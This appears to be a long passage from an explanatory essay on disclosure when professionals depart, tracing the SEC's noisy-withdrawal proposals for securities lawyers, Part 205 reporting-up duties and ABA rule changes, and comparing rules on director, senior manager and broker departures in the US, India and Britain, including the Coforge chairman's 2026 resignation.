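The first case concerned the merger of National Student Marketing Corporation with an insurance company, Interstate National, in October 1969. Shareholders had approved the merger based on accounts that showed a profit. At the closing, the lawyers learned that the accountants wanted corrections that would turn the profit into a loss, but they completed the deal anyway. The SEC sued the company, its lawyers and others in 1972. It argued that the lawyers should have insisted on new accounts and a new shareholder vote. If their clients refused, the SEC argued, the lawyers should have stopped representing them and told the SEC.

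In 1978 a federal court held that Interstate's lawyers had aided and abetted securities fraud by staying silent and letting the merger go ahead. The court said they should at least have tried to delay it until shareholders had the new figures, but refused to issue an injunction against them. National Student Marketing's own law firm had already settled. The SEC had established that lawyers can't simply close a deal they know to be misleading, but the court did not decide whether they must also report the client to the SEC.

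In *Carter and Johnson* (1981), the SEC reviewed an administrative judge's finding that two lawyers had aided and abetted a client's violations. The lawyers had failed to correct the client's misstatements about its earnings. According to the SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2002), the agency reversed the judge's decision and imposed no sanction because the existing ethical standards did not clearly prohibit what the lawyers had done.

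The SEC did announce a standard for the future. A lawyer who knew that a client was substantially and continuously failing to meet its disclosure duties had to take prompt steps to end the failure. The lawyer could begin by advising the client to make accurate disclosures. If that failed, the lawyer might have to approach the board or enlist other managers. The SEC did not require lawyers to tell anyone outside the company.

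Private lawyers strongly opposed even this. The SEC's general counsel later doubted that the agency had the time or expertise to write an ethics code. By 1988, the SEC's policy was generally to discipline lawyers only after a court or agency had found that their conduct broke securities law. In *Gutfreund*, a 1992 report on a brokerage firm, the SEC went further and said that legal officers who learn of misconduct must make sure someone deals with it. It listed resignation and disclosure to regulators among the possible steps.

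The third case came from a different agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings and loan companies. In March 1992 it brought charges against Kaye Scholer, a large New York law firm that had represented Charles Keating's failed Lincoln Savings and Loan. The agency sought $275 million and froze much of the firm's property. It alleged that the firm had misled bank examiners and withheld facts from them, including why Lincoln's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had resigned. Kaye Scholer settled within a week for $41 million without admitting wrongdoing.

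Because the firm settled, no court ruled on what it should have disclosed. The settlement is also poor evidence of guilt, since a law firm whose assets are frozen may not survive long enough to defend itself. A New York disciplinary panel later cleared the firm's lawyers.

In Formal Opinion 93-375, as Spahn (2000) summarizes it, the ABA's ethics committee concluded that a lawyer who represents a bank in an examination may not lie but does not have to volunteer problems. Even if the client lies to the examiner in the lawyer's presence, the lawyer does not have to make a noisy withdrawal immediately, though resignation may eventually become necessary. The lawyer must disown any work that the client is going to use for fraud.

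### Is noisy withdrawal just disclosure?

Critics of noisy withdrawal can argue that it lets lawyers reveal a client's fraud while pretending not to. Suppose that one borrower in 100 commits fraud, and that lawyers disaffirm their opinions in 20% of those cases but in only one of every 5,000 honest loans. A bank that learns of a disaffirmance should then put the probability of fraud at 91%. The bank would learn little more from an outright accusation, except where to look.

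The figure depends on how often lawyers disaffirm for innocent reasons. If they also disaffirm to correct honest mistakes in one of every 200 honest loans, the probability of fraud falls to 29%. New York's rule covered opinions based on inaccurate information as well as fraud, so disaffirmance there may have revealed less about the client. The bank would still know it couldn't rely on the letter.

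Critics also defend confidentiality on the usual ground that clients who fear disclosure will hide their plans from their lawyers. Moser and Keller (2004), in *Sarbanes-Oxley 307*, warn that rules forcing lawyers to withdraw and report would turn trusted counselors into informers. Goodman's behavior gives this argument some support, since he would not explain the fraud without a promise of secrecy. But although confidentiality gave Singer Hutner a chance to stop him, the firm failed to do so. It kept his secret from lenders, and he continued to deceive the firm.

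Defenders of noisy withdrawal reply that the lawyer is only taking back a false assurance. The bank lent money partly because the lawyer vouched for the contracts in a letter. If she learns that the contracts are false and doesn't withdraw the letter, the bank keeps relying on a statement she knows is wrong. A client's right to confidentiality should not allow it to use its lawyer's credibility to commit fraud.

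This is a good reason to allow disaffirmance, but disaffirming an opinion letter still discloses something about the client. When a lawyer suddenly withdraws a letter, the bank has a reason to suspect fraud that it wouldn't have had if it had never received one. The bank therefore ends up with more information than it started with, and the justification is that the lawyer helped to mislead it.

That justification doesn't cover people to whom the lawyer gave no assurance. The New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 1994-8* (1994) considers a property buyer's lawyer who learns before the sale that the buyer and seller plan to evade transfer tax. The lawyer must tell the client to stop and withdraw if the client refuses, but may not disclose a former client's past fraud. If the lawyer has sent the tax authority nothing, there is no document to disaffirm, and the authority may never learn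 why the lawyer left.

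## The SEC's proposal to make lawyers' withdrawal public, 2002 to 2003

In November 2002 the SEC proposed to require some lawyers to make a "noisy withdrawal". If they could not get a company to deal with a serious violation, they would have had to stop representing it and notify the SEC. Two months later the SEC proposed an alternative in which the company would announce the lawyer's departure to investors. It adopted neither proposal. Securities lawyers must take evidence of wrongdoing as far as the board, but no SEC rule requires them to tell anyone outside the company if the board ignores them.

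### Congress steps in after Enron

After Enron collapsed, a group of law professors, including Richard Painter, urged the SEC to make lawyers report misconduct to a company's management. The SEC's general counsel replied in March 2002 that such a large change should come from Congress. According to the SEC, Senator John Edwards learned of the exchange and sponsored the amendment that became Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Senator Michael Enzi, who usually wanted states to regulate the professions, supported federal rules because he thought the state bars had failed.

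Section 307 required the SEC to set "minimum standards of professional conduct" for lawyers who represent public companies before it. The standards had to require lawyers to report evidence of a violation to the company's chief legal officer or chief executive and, if that person did not respond appropriately, to the board or its independent directors. The SEC had 180 days from July 30, 2002, to issue the rules.

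### Part 205: the duty to report up

The SEC received 167 comment letters on its proposal, 44 of them from abroad. On January 23, 2003, it approved the reporting-up rules, known as Part 205, and postponed a decision on withdrawal. Part 205 took effect on August 5, 2003, and covers lawyers who advise a company on its SEC filings, including those who advise that a document need not be filed. It does not cover a lawyer who drafts a contract without knowing that it will end up in a filing.

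The duty has four steps:

1. A lawyer who becomes aware of evidence of a material violation must report it "forthwith" to the chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive, under the wording in the Code of Federal Regulations. Violations include breaches of securities law and of managers' duties to the company.
2. The chief legal officer must look into the report. Unless he or she reasonably believes there is no violation, the officer must take reasonable steps to get the company to respond appropriately.
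3. If the lawyer does not get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, the report goes to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board.
4. A lawyer who is still dissatisfied must explain why to the people who received the report.

A company can also set up a "qualified legal compliance committee" of its directors to receive these reports. A lawyer who reports to that committee has no further duty to judge the company's response.

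The SEC first proposed a trigger based on what a lawyer would "reasonably believe". In a comment letter supported by about 50 academics, the law professors Koniak, Cramton and Cohen (2002) objected that courts would read this as requiring an actual belief. Self-defense law uses the phrase that way to discourage people from acting too readily, but Congress wanted lawyers to speak up. The professors proposed asking what a "prudent and competent" lawyer would conclude.

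The SEC adopted that figure but worded the standard as a double negative. A lawyer must report credible evidence if it would be unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer not to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely. Suppose a company's lawyer finds emails that hint at fictitious sales. She has no duty to report them if competent lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether they make a violation likely.

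The company can also satisfy her easily. Under the final rule, the SEC counts a response as appropriate if the board has approved a review by another lawyer, who advises that the company has a "colorable defense". The defense only has to be one a lawyer could properly argue, which is a much lower standard than being likely to succeed.

Part 205 never requires a lawyer to report outside the company, but it permits a lawyer to reveal confidential information to the SEC to prevent a material violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or investors. A lawyer may also do so to repair such injury if the company used the lawyer's services to cause it, or to prevent perjury or a fraud on the SEC.

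### The first version: the lawyer tells the SEC

Under the November 2002 proposal, a lawyer had to act only after reporting up and getting no appropriate response. The lawyer also had to reasonably believe that a material violation was under way or about to occur, and that it was likely to cause substantial injury to the finances or property of the company or its investors. An outside lawyer then had to do three things:

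- withdraw at once from all work for the company, citing "professional considerations";
- notify the SEC of the withdrawal in writing within one business day, using the same phrase;
- promptly disaffirm any part of an SEC filing that the lawyer had helped prepare and reasonably believed was or might be materially false or misleading.

The SEC chose the phrase "professional considerations" because it would show that the lawyer had not left over fees or legal strategy, while keeping the facts confidential. It thought a silent withdrawal would probably help the company continue the violation. The chief legal officer would also have had to tell any replacement lawyer why the previous one had left, a warning that OPM's second law firm never got.

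The proposal let in-house lawyers keep their jobs, because the SEC thought it too harsh to make them resign. It gave them one business day to notify the SEC that they intended to disaffirm a filing, and then required them to disaffirm it promptly. An in-house lawyer who had not worked on any tainted filing did not have to tell the SEC anything.

If the violation was over, both kinds of lawyer could take these steps but did not have to. However, the SEC counted an uncorrected misstatement as a continuing violation for as long as investors might rely on it, so a lawyer could still have to withdraw over false accounts from the previous year.

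The proposal also covered lawyers who were fired before they could withdraw. In August 2002 the Florida Bar's governors had voted 22 to 15 that a lawyer fired by a large corporation could not report his concerns about its accounts to the SEC. The SEC proposed to let fired lawyers disaffirm their work and say they believed they had lost their jobs for reporting a violation.

None of this applied to a lawyer who had reported to a compliance committee. If the company then defied the committee, the committee's members, the chief legal officer and the chief executive would each have had to notify the SEC.

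### The second version: the company tells investors

Under the alternative the SEC proposed in January 2003, an outside lawyer would still have to withdraw, but would tell only the company, in writing, that the reason was "professional considerations". An in-house lawyer would stop working on the matter and tell the company in writing that its response was inadequate. The company would then have two business days to report the notice, "and the circumstances related thereto", on Form 8-K. If it did not, the lawyer would be allowed but not required to tell the SEC about the notice.

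This version set a higher threshold, requiring the lawyer to reasonably conclude that there was "substantial evidence" of a continuing or imminent violation. It had no disaffirmance provision and did not apply to past violations. It also excused a lawyer from withdrawing if a court or another authority over the lawyer forbade it.

The SEC asked whether a company should be able to keep the notice of a lawyer's withdrawal private if a committee of independent directors, advised by an uninvolved lawyer, decided that the departing lawyer had acted unreasonably or that the company had since dealt with the problem.

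The SEC expected either version to produce about ten disclosures a year. With about 18,200 companies covered, that is one company in 1,820.

### The same departure under both rules

The following invented example assumes that one version or the other is in force. An outside lawyer has helped a medical equipment maker write its quarterly report, which shows sales of $30 million. She finds secret agreements that let distributors return $12 million of the goods, so the company should not have counted those sales. The company plans to use the report to sell new shares in July. She tells the chief legal officer on June 1, 2026 and the audit committee a week later. On Monday, June 22, the committee replies that it will do nothing, and she withdraws that day.

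| | November 2002 version | January 2003 version |
|---|---|---|
| What the SEC learns | By June 23, that she left for "professional considerations". Soon afterward, that she disaffirms the quarterly report. | By June 24, whatever the company puts in its 8-K |
| What investors learn | Nothing, unless the SEC or the company acts | By June 24, that she gave notice, and the company's account of the circumstances |
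| Who identifies the suspect document | The lawyer, to the SEC | The company, if anyone |
| If the company files nothing | The SEC already knows | She may tell the SEC that she gave notice |

Under the first version, the SEC would know which report to examine, but if it moved slowly, investors might still buy the new shares in July. Under the second, investors would have a warning within two days, but the company that the lawyer suspects of fraud would write it. The warning might say that she left after "a difference of opinion about distributor contracts".

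Item 304 addresses that problem by requiring a former auditor to state in a public letter whether it agrees with the company's account. The SEC's alternative included no such letter from the lawyer. She could use Part 205's permissive disclosure provision to tell the SEC that the 8-K was misleading, but investors would not see what she wrote.

The SEC could have combined the two versions, because each made up for the other's weakness. The lawyer would have given the agency her disaffirmance in confidence, and the company would have announced her departure, but this would have drawn the objections made to both versions.

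### Would clients stop confiding in their lawyers?

More commenters opposed the first version than supported it, and most wanted the SEC to wait. The ABA warned of "creating divided loyalties and driving a wedge into the attorney-client relationship". Others predicted that companies would shut lawyers out of meetings where they might hear something reportable.

The Association of the Bar of the City of New York (2003), now the New York City Bar Association, thought the proposal would do the most damage in internal investigations. Employees talk to the company's lawyers largely because they expect their answers to stay inside the company. If they thought those lawyers might become government informants, they would say less, and the company would find and correct less misconduct. The association thought it made little difference whether the lawyer or the company had to report the withdrawal,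 because a client would fear it either way.

The professors replied that clients already faced this risk. Most states let lawyers disclose confidences to prevent or rectify a client's fraud, and four, including Florida, New Jersey and Virginia, required it. Nobody claimed that lawyers and clients in those four states had stopped talking. Public Citizen (2003), a consumer group, added that the worst offenders already hide their conduct from reputable lawyers, and that other companies have to confide in their lawyers because securities law is too complicated to manage alone.

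The states' experience is good evidence against the most dire predictions, but it doesn't show that the rule would have had no effect. Public Citizen itself argued that requiring disclosure would change lawyers' behavior in a way that allowing it had not. It pointed out that Texas had allowed lawyers to disclose Enron's fraud, but apparently none did. If lawyers would behave differently under a requirement, clients might too. The four states with mandatory disclosure are the better comparison, but neither side had measured how much clients there told their lawyers.

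The second version also created a risk that the public account of the "circumstances" would reveal something a client had said, which a notice citing "professional considerations" does not do. The SEC recognized this and asked whether companies should report only the fact of the notice.

### Did the SEC have the power?

Section 307 does not mention withdrawal, and the Association of the Bar of the City of New York argued that an agency has only the powers Congress gives it. An agency can override state law only within those powers. The association also thought it improper for the SEC, which prosecutes companies, to regulate the lawyers who defend them.

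Public Citizen relied on the wording of the statute, in which Congress told the SEC to issue "rules" setting minimum "standards", "including a rule" on reporting up. On this reading, reporting up is a minimum, and the SEC would have done less than Congress ordered if it had required nothing more.

Public Citizen's reading of the text was stronger, since "including" normally introduces one item among several. But that doesn't settle how far the SEC could go. Congress spelled out only a duty to tell the client's board, and a duty to notify a regulator goes much further. No court has ruled on the point because the SEC never adopted the rule. The agency would find it harder to win today, since the Supreme Court held in 2024 that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

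### Did the proposals conflict with state rules?

The SEC's proposal conflicted little with state rules on withdrawal and disaffirmance. State rules already required lawyers to withdraw if staying would assist a fraud, and most let them disaffirm their work. Even the District of Columbia, which was stricter than most about confidentiality, let lawyers retract a document containing their own material misrepresentation if others would be harmed by relying on it.

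Public Citizen also had a precedent in the federal patent office, where lawyers had to reveal a client's fraud on the office even if state rules treated the information as confidential. In *Sperry v. Florida* (1963), the Supreme Court had held that a state could not use its licensing rules to stop someone from doing patent work that federal rules allowed.

The New York association had a stronger point about the breadth of the duty. A lawyer would have had to give up all work for the company, even a patent lawsuit unrelated to the violation. That could delay the case and hurt the client, whereas state rules require a departing lawyer to avoid unnecessary harm. The SEC could have fixed this by limiting withdrawal to work related to the violation, and in January 2003 it asked whether it should.

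Foreign lawyers had the most serious conflict, because some said that notifying the SEC would break the law in their own countries. The second version of the proposal, which was partly a response to them, would have let a foreign lawyer withdraw without contacting the SEC.

### False alarms

The New York association predicted that a public notice would almost always lead investors to sell the company's shares immediately, perhaps without good reason. Lawyers and clients often disagree over close questions, and a lawyer who feared discipline by the SEC might leave over a minor disagreement. The association also feared the opposite, that investors would see so many empty warnings that they would ignore them.

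Those two fears apply to different situations. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of the 18,200 companies have a serious continuing violation. If lawyers send notices at 5% of those companies and at one in 18,000 of the others, about nine of the ten notices each year will be accurate, and a sharp fall in the share price will usually be justified. If nervous lawyers instead send notices at 10% of the companies with violations and at one in 200 of the rest, there will be about 108 notices a year, of which only 17% will be accurate. Investors would learn to discount them, though perhaps only after several innocent companies had been harmed.

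The SEC's conditions made the first case more likely. A lawyer had to go through the board before leaving, and the company could avoid a withdrawal by getting advice that it had a colorable defense. But an innocent company that did receive a notice would have had little protection. The New York association called the proposed review by independent directors useless, because they would have two days for an investigation that normally takes weeks or months. The association opposed both versions of the proposal, but it preferred the first version's confidential notice to a public one, since the company could then explain itself to the SEC before investors heard anything.

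The association also rejected the comparison with auditors, because a lawyer's advice is for the client, not investors. This is true of most legal work, but much less true when a lawyer helps write the company's filings, because investors read them even though they don't know who drafted them.

### Does reporting up work without a credible exit?

The New York association wanted the SEC to see whether having lawyers report misconduct up within the company worked before making their withdrawal public. It argued that directors would be foolhardy to ignore a lawyer's warning, given what they and the company stood to lose.

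Koniak and colleagues answered that some boards are reluctant to oppose managers who break the law. If a lawyer can only leave quietly, such a board can hire another lawyer and continue the fraud until that lawyer leaves too. If everyone knows that the lawyer must notify the SEC when leaving, the board has a strong reason to fix the problem first. The professors found it hard to imagine a board that would let the SEC be notified instead of fixing the problem.

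It is easier to imagine than they allowed. OPM needed new fraudulent loans to survive, so stopping would have ruined it just as surely as exposure would. A board might also sincerely believe that its lawyer was wrong. In both cases a notice would help, because the SEC could stop the fraud or settle the disagreement.

Public Citizen made the most persuasive argument for the rule: reporting up works best at companies with honest directors, which need it least, and worst where the board is passive or controlled by managers. If reporting up worked everywhere, lawyers would never need to make a noisy withdrawal, and the rule would do little harm, though clients might still become more guarded. Still, the association's case for waiting assumed that someone would later check whether reporting up was working. Outsiders have had little means of checking, because lawyers' reports to boards are confidential.

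Public Citizen objected to the second version because it required two steps, achieved less than the first version's single step, and relied on disclosure by a company that had already refused to act. It also wanted a safe harbor from lawsuits for lawyers who withdrew in good faith, because it expected many to hesitate to withdraw without one. Part 205 gained a safe harbor, but it covers reporting under the rules that the SEC did adopt.

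### The ABA changes its model rules

In August 2003, within days of Part 205 taking effect, the ABA's House of Delegates voted 218 to 201 to let lawyers disclose a client's financial fraud. Under the amended Model Rule 1.6, a lawyer may reveal confidences to prevent a crime or fraud that is reasonably certain to cause substantial financial injury, or to prevent, mitigate or rectify the injury. The lawyer may do so only if the client used the lawyer's services to further the crime or fraud.

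The House also amended Model Rule 1.13, on organizations as clients. If a lawyer reports a clear violation to the board and the board fails to deal with it, the lawyer may now report it outside the organization, but only as far as necessary to prevent substantial injury to the organization itself. Lawyers hired to investigate an alleged violation, or to defend the organization against a claim arising from one, may not do this.

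These rules go further than the SEC's proposal in one respect. The lawyer for the medical equipment maker could describe the secret agreements and warn someone other than the SEC, but she could also choose to say nothing.

The model rules bind lawyers only in states that adopt them, and California did not follow the ABA. California lawyers may reveal a confidence to prevent a crime likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm, but not to prevent financial fraud.

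State bars also challenged Part 205 itself. In July 2003 the Washington State Bar Association advised its members that Part 205's permission alone did not allow them to reveal confidences to the SEC. The SEC's general counsel replied that the federal rule prevailed. A committee of the California bar then questioned whether it did.

The SEC had noticed in 2002 that a lawyer who keeps quiet obeys both a federal rule that permits disclosure and a state rule that forbids it. Keeping quiet is also safest for the lawyer, so the stricter state rule is likely to prevail in practice even if the SEC is right about the law. A mandatory notice would have forced the courts to decide which rule took precedence.

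### Enforcement, and the proposal's status in 2026

In a speech in March 2022, SEC commissioner Allison Herren Lee said that the agency had not found any violations of the reporting-up rule in almost 20 years. Lawyers may nearly always comply, but the rule is also hard to enforce. The SEC would have to prove that no prudent lawyer could have read the evidence as innocent, and much of the proof would be in privileged conversations. Private parties cannot sue under Part 205.

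Koniak and colleagues had also foreseen that it might be impossible to hold any one lawyer responsible, because large law firms divide securities work among many lawyers. So they asked the SEC to discipline whole firms as well as individuals.

Lee urged the SEC to write fuller standards under Section 307. Her suggestions mostly concerned the quality and independence of lawyers' advice. The SEC did not revive the withdrawal proposal.

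In August 2023, under pressure from the federal government over lawyers' role in money laundering, the ABA strengthened the duty to withdraw by amending Model Rule 1.16. The rule now requires lawyers to assess the facts of each representation before they accept it and as it continues. They must refuse or withdraw if a client persists in seeking to use their services for a crime or fraud after the lawyer has explained that they can't assist. The amendment doesn't require lawyers to notify anyone, so in states that adopt it, more lawyers may withdraw silently.

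The SEC has not adopted either version of its proposal. After more than 20 years, it would almost certainly have to propose a rule again and invite new comments, which is unlikely given its current preference for deregulation. In 2026 the medical equipment maker's lawyer would have to take her evidence to the board and stop helping with the share sale. She could warn the SEC, but investors might never learn that she had left.

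## Disclosure when directors, senior managers and brokers leave

Auditors and law firms are outside organizations with other clients, whereas a person who leaves a job may depend on the company for a reference. Rules about departing individuals are therefore a closer guide to the position of employees, including those at AI developers. The American and Indian rules on directors exist mainly to warn investors about the company. The British rule on senior managers at financial firms and the American rule on brokers mainly warn regulators and future employers about the person who left.

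| Rule | Who gives the reason | Who learns it | What protects the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 5.02(a) of Form 8-K (US directors) | The company, and the director if he or she chooses to reply | The public | Nothing in the rule itself |
| India's rule on independent directors | The director, in a letter the company must publish | The public | Nothing in the rule itself |
| Form C (senior managers at British financial firms) | The firm | The regulator | Qualified privilege |
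| Form U5 (US brokers) | The firm | Regulators, other brokerage firms and, in part, the public | Absolute privilege in New York and California, qualified privilege in some other states |

A qualified privilege protects a speaker from a defamation suit unless the speaker acted in bad faith, for example by knowingly making a false statement, whereas an absolute privilege protects the speaker even then.

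### American directors who resign over a disagreement

An American public company has four business days to report a director's departure. Under Item 5.02(a), it must explain a resignation only if the director left because of a disagreement over the company's "operations, policies or practices" and an executive officer knew of the disagreement. The company must then briefly describe the disagreement and give the director a copy of the disclosure by the day it files. The director may write back to say whether the description is right, and the company must publish the letter within two business days of receiving it. The process for auditors under Item 304 is much the same, except that the company must ask the auditor for a reply.

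Senior managers who aren't directors fall under Item 5.02(b), which requires no reason even if they left over a disagreement.

Gerdes explains in *Boardroom Brawls* that, from 1979, a company had to disclose a dispute with a departing director only if the director described it in a letter and asked for it to be made public. The SEC had proposed a broader rule in 1978 but narrowed it after companies objected. It returned to the broader approach in August 2004, after Enron.

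A resignation at Hewlett-Packard soon tested the new rule. On May 18, 2006, the company's board learned which director had leaked information to the press, and voted to ask him to resign. Another director, Thomas Perkins, thought the chairman should have dealt with the leak privately. He objected for much of a 90-minute discussion, then resigned and walked out. The company reported his resignation four days later without mentioning the argument. Its lawyers had advised that Perkins disagreed only with the chairman, not with the company.

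The SEC rejected that distinction in its *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings, Making Findings, and Imposing a Cease-and-Desist Order* (2007). It found that Perkins had disagreed with a board decision about corporate governance and the handling of sensitive information. Investors got no explanation until September 2006, and only after Perkins and the SEC's staff began asking questions. *HP settles with SEC in dispute arising from leak probe* (Parloff, 2007) reported that the company paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

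Companies almost never report that a director resigned over a disagreement. In *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, Eckstein and Granov examined 3,825 director resignations at S&P 500 companies between 2016 and 2024 and found that companies attributed only four to a disagreement. Those four disclosures tended to come after the conflict was public.

Most of the other 3,821 directors probably left for ordinary reasons such as age. But in a 2009 survey, 26% of directors who had resigned or planned to resign from a board cited concerns about personal liability and reputation. Such a concern isn't necessarily a disagreement, so a company can often leave it out without breaking the rule.

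Eckstein and Granov also describe Peter Thiel's departure from Meta's board in 2022. Meta reported no disagreement, but news reports later described his objections to its spending on the metaverse. The case shows how hard the rule is to enforce when the director doesn't contradict the company. It doesn't prove that Meta broke the rule, since a director can oppose a policy and leave for another reason.

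Directors who resign may stay quiet because other boards might see them as troublemakers, or because they don't want to embarrass friends. Eckstein and Granov add the fear of personal liability, and point to two Delaware decisions from 2013. In one, *Puda Coal*, independent directors discovered that the chairman had taken most of the company's assets. They resigned, which left him in sole control, and the court refused to dismiss a claim that they had breached their duties by leaving. The case gives directors a good reason to stay and fight, but it is a weaker explanation for silence, because the alleged breach was abandoning the company, not criticizing it.

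### India's "no other material reasons"

India's listing rules require an independent director who resigns to give detailed reasons, whether or not there was a disagreement, and to confirm that there are no other material reasons. The company must send both statements to the stock exchanges within seven days of the resignation. Since 2023, companies have also had to publish senior managers' resignation letters, including any reasons they give, but the managers don't have to confirm that there are no others.

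Confirming that there was no other material reason for leaving makes it riskier for a director to leave something out. A director who resigns over a quarrel may be able to hide it without lying by writing only that he is busy. If he also gives the confirmation, he makes a false statement that somebody may later expose.

### The Coforge chairman's resignation

O. P. Bhatt, a former head of the State Bank of India, became chairman of the Indian technology company Coforge in June 2024. His term ran until April 2027, and the company asked shareholders to extend it to 2032. Because he had turned 75, he needed 75% of the votes. At the annual meeting on August 24, 2026, he got 65.47%. The private equity firm Advent International, which owned about a fifth of the company, voted against him.

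Meanwhile, Coforge's internal auditor, KPMG, was reviewing an exercise in which the directors had rated each other that spring. The chairman's category had received the lowest rating. According to the company, only Bhatt and D. K. Singh, who led the board's nomination and remuneration committee, had seen the full reports, and they didn't tell the other directors about that result. The board asked Bhatt to explain and was still considering his answer when he resigned on September 8.

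Bhatt wrote that he was leaving because of a disagreement over "the characteristics of my good faith actions in the Board evaluation process", and confirmed that there were no other material reasons, according to Business Today's *Coforge shares in focus as Chairman OP Bhatt resigns after internal audit* (2026). But the company said in its filing that his resignation "followed the concerns identified in the internal audit review" and the board's request for an explanation. The New Indian Express reports that Coforge denied any connection with its accounts or business performance.

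The shares fell as much as 8.7% the next day and closed down 5.25%, at ₹1,847, according to *OP Bhatt quits as Coforge chair after internal audit flags disclosure gaps* (Das, 2026). These figures include any movement in the wider market, so they aren't abnormal returns. Investors already knew that Bhatt had lost the vote and would probably leave by April. They may have been reacting to the suggestion that he had hidden something, to the prospect of a longer fight on the board, or to Advent's growing influence.

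Three days after Bhatt left, Coforge announced that Singh had resigned too. Singh made the same confirmation as Bhatt but gave broader reasons, describing "differences and tension" between independent and executive directors. He also said new board members could change the company's direction on strategy, transparency and pay. Mint's *After chairman Bhatt, Coforge NRC chief Singh quits, cites differences in board* notes that two Advent executives had joined the board after an acquisition in April, along with the man now serving as interim chairman, who became a senior adviser to Advent in 2024. Business Standard's *Coforge NRC chair resigns citing differences, tension between directors* (2026) reports that Coforge called Singh's claim "unfounded" and an "afterthought". According to Mint, the company also pointed out that Singh had accepted a second term of five years, starting in February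 2026, after a first term of two years.

If Singh was right about the tension, Bhatt's confirmation may have been incomplete. In his letter, Bhatt blamed only the evaluation dispute, although he had lost a shareholder vote two weeks before. Shriram Subramanian of InGovern, which advises shareholders on how to vote, thought the company was presenting a conflict between Bhatt and Advent over strategy as a matter of board evaluation. But KPMG's finding gives Coforge's account some support, and it implicated Singh, who therefore had an obvious reason to change the subject. Business Standard's *Coforge board flagged concerns over OP Bhatt before extension was rejected* (2026) quotes insiders who said Bhatt had never dissented at the meetings he chaired. They spoke anonymously, and one was a member of the board that had fallen out with him.

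The Indian rule got both directors' reasons published within days, but Bhatt's were so vague that investors needed the company's filing to understand them. The company had more to gain than he did from being specific, because the facts it disclosed reflected badly on him. It also didn't have to confirm that its account was complete.

An American company would probably have had to report Bhatt's departure as a disagreement under Item 5.02(a). The dispute concerned how the board ran its own affairs, as the one at Hewlett-Packard did. But an American director could have left without writing a letter.

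### Do director departures predict trouble?

Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, studied 7,154 departures of independent directors from American companies between 1999 and 2010. They looked for unexpected departures instead of relying on the stated reasons for leaving.

Their simplest measure counted any director who left before the age of 70. The other two used a statistical model to estimate each director's chance of staying another year, based on facts such as age, other jobs and attendance. One of these also used the company's characteristics, including its recent performance. They called a departure a surprise if the director's estimated chance of staying was above 75%. Suppose the model gives a 58-year-old director a 90% chance of staying and a 73-year-old a 60% chance. If both leave, only the younger director's departure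 counts as a surprise.

Companies performed worse after surprise departures. Over the next 12 months they were more likely to restate their earnings, face a securities fraud lawsuit or make an acquisition that investors disliked. Share prices also fell when companies announced these departures. The study found no increase in such events after expected departures.

Trouble may follow a director's departure because the company has lost a good director, or because the director saw trouble coming and left. To separate these explanations, the researchers looked at 124 directors who died in office. These directors did not leave because they foresaw trouble, so if the loss itself caused the trouble, trouble should follow their deaths too. The researchers found no significant increase in trouble after the deaths, and concluded that directors more often leave because they see problems ahead. With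 only 124 deaths, though, the test could have missed a modest effect.

Outsiders can therefore learn something from an unexplained departure if they know enough about the person to tell that it was unusual. But the companies lose experienced directors when they need them most. Fahlenbrach and colleagues suggest pay plans that make it costly to quit before bad news. Such plans might keep more directors in place, but investors would then lose some of the warning that departures give.

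Agrawal and Chen (2017), in *Boardroom brawls*, studied open disputes. They identified 181 resignations caused by a dispute, out of about 1,100 from 1994 to 2006 in which the director had written a letter. Share prices fell significantly on the news, according to Gerdes, and fell further when the departing director was an insider. The companies were already performing poorly and were more likely than others to be delisted within a year. Most of these cases predate the 2004 change. Before then, disclosure depended on the director asking for it, so the sample probably overrepresents the angriest directors and the worst disputes.

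Some directors fall between these extremes and give a reason that nobody can check. Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues found in *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth* that vague, unverifiable or missing reasons were associated with poor results before and after the resignation. Investors partly saw through them, and share prices fell. Requiring directors to give reasons can therefore be useful even when they dodge the question, because some investors notice.

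### British notices about senior managers

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in Britain need a regulator's approval for their most senior managers. When one of these managers leaves, the firm must send a notice called Form C to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority, depending on the job. The FCA's deadline is seven business days. The firm must give more detail and warn the FCA as soon as practicable if it dismissed or suspended the manager, if the manager resigned while under investigation, or if it has other information that casts doubt on the manager's fitness.

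The regulator doesn't publish the reasons, but a future employer in the industry can learn some of them. Before filling a senior job, the employer must ask for references from the candidate's employers over the past six years. Those references must cover serious misconduct, and a firm can't agree in a settlement to leave it out.

The firm has some protection from a defamation suit if it reports honestly, but it must also be careful. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), an insurance salesman couldn't find work after a reference described him as dishonest. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that an employer can be liable for a careless reference even if it believed what it wrote.

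Form C records only the firm's account of a manager's departure. If a risk officer quits because the bank ignored her warnings, the bank may report only that she resigned. She can go to the regulator herself, but the form doesn't require her to.

### Form U5 and the fear of defamation suits

When a broker leaves an American brokerage firm, the firm must file Form U5 within 30 days with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulator, and give the broker a copy. The firm marks the departure as voluntary, a discharge, "permitted to resign", a death or "other", and must explain any departure that isn't voluntary or a death. It must also disclose whether the broker left after allegations of fraud, theft or breaking investment rules. Other firms check the form before hiring the broker, and investors can see some of the information on FINRA's BrokerCheck website.

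Brokers whose careers suffer often claim that their Form U5 was defamatory. In *Baravati v. Josephthal* (1994), a federal appeals court upheld an arbitration award, including $120,000 in punitive damages, against a firm over a false U5.

A firm that fears such claims has little reason to be candid. Suppose it dismisses a broker because it strongly suspects that he forged a client's signature. If it writes this on the form, it faces a 10% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $400,000, which is an expected cost of $40,000. The warning would benefit his next employer and its clients, not the firm. The firm may therefore write "loss of confidence", and the next employer learns very little. FINRA can discipline firms for incomplete forms, but it must first find out what the firm knew.

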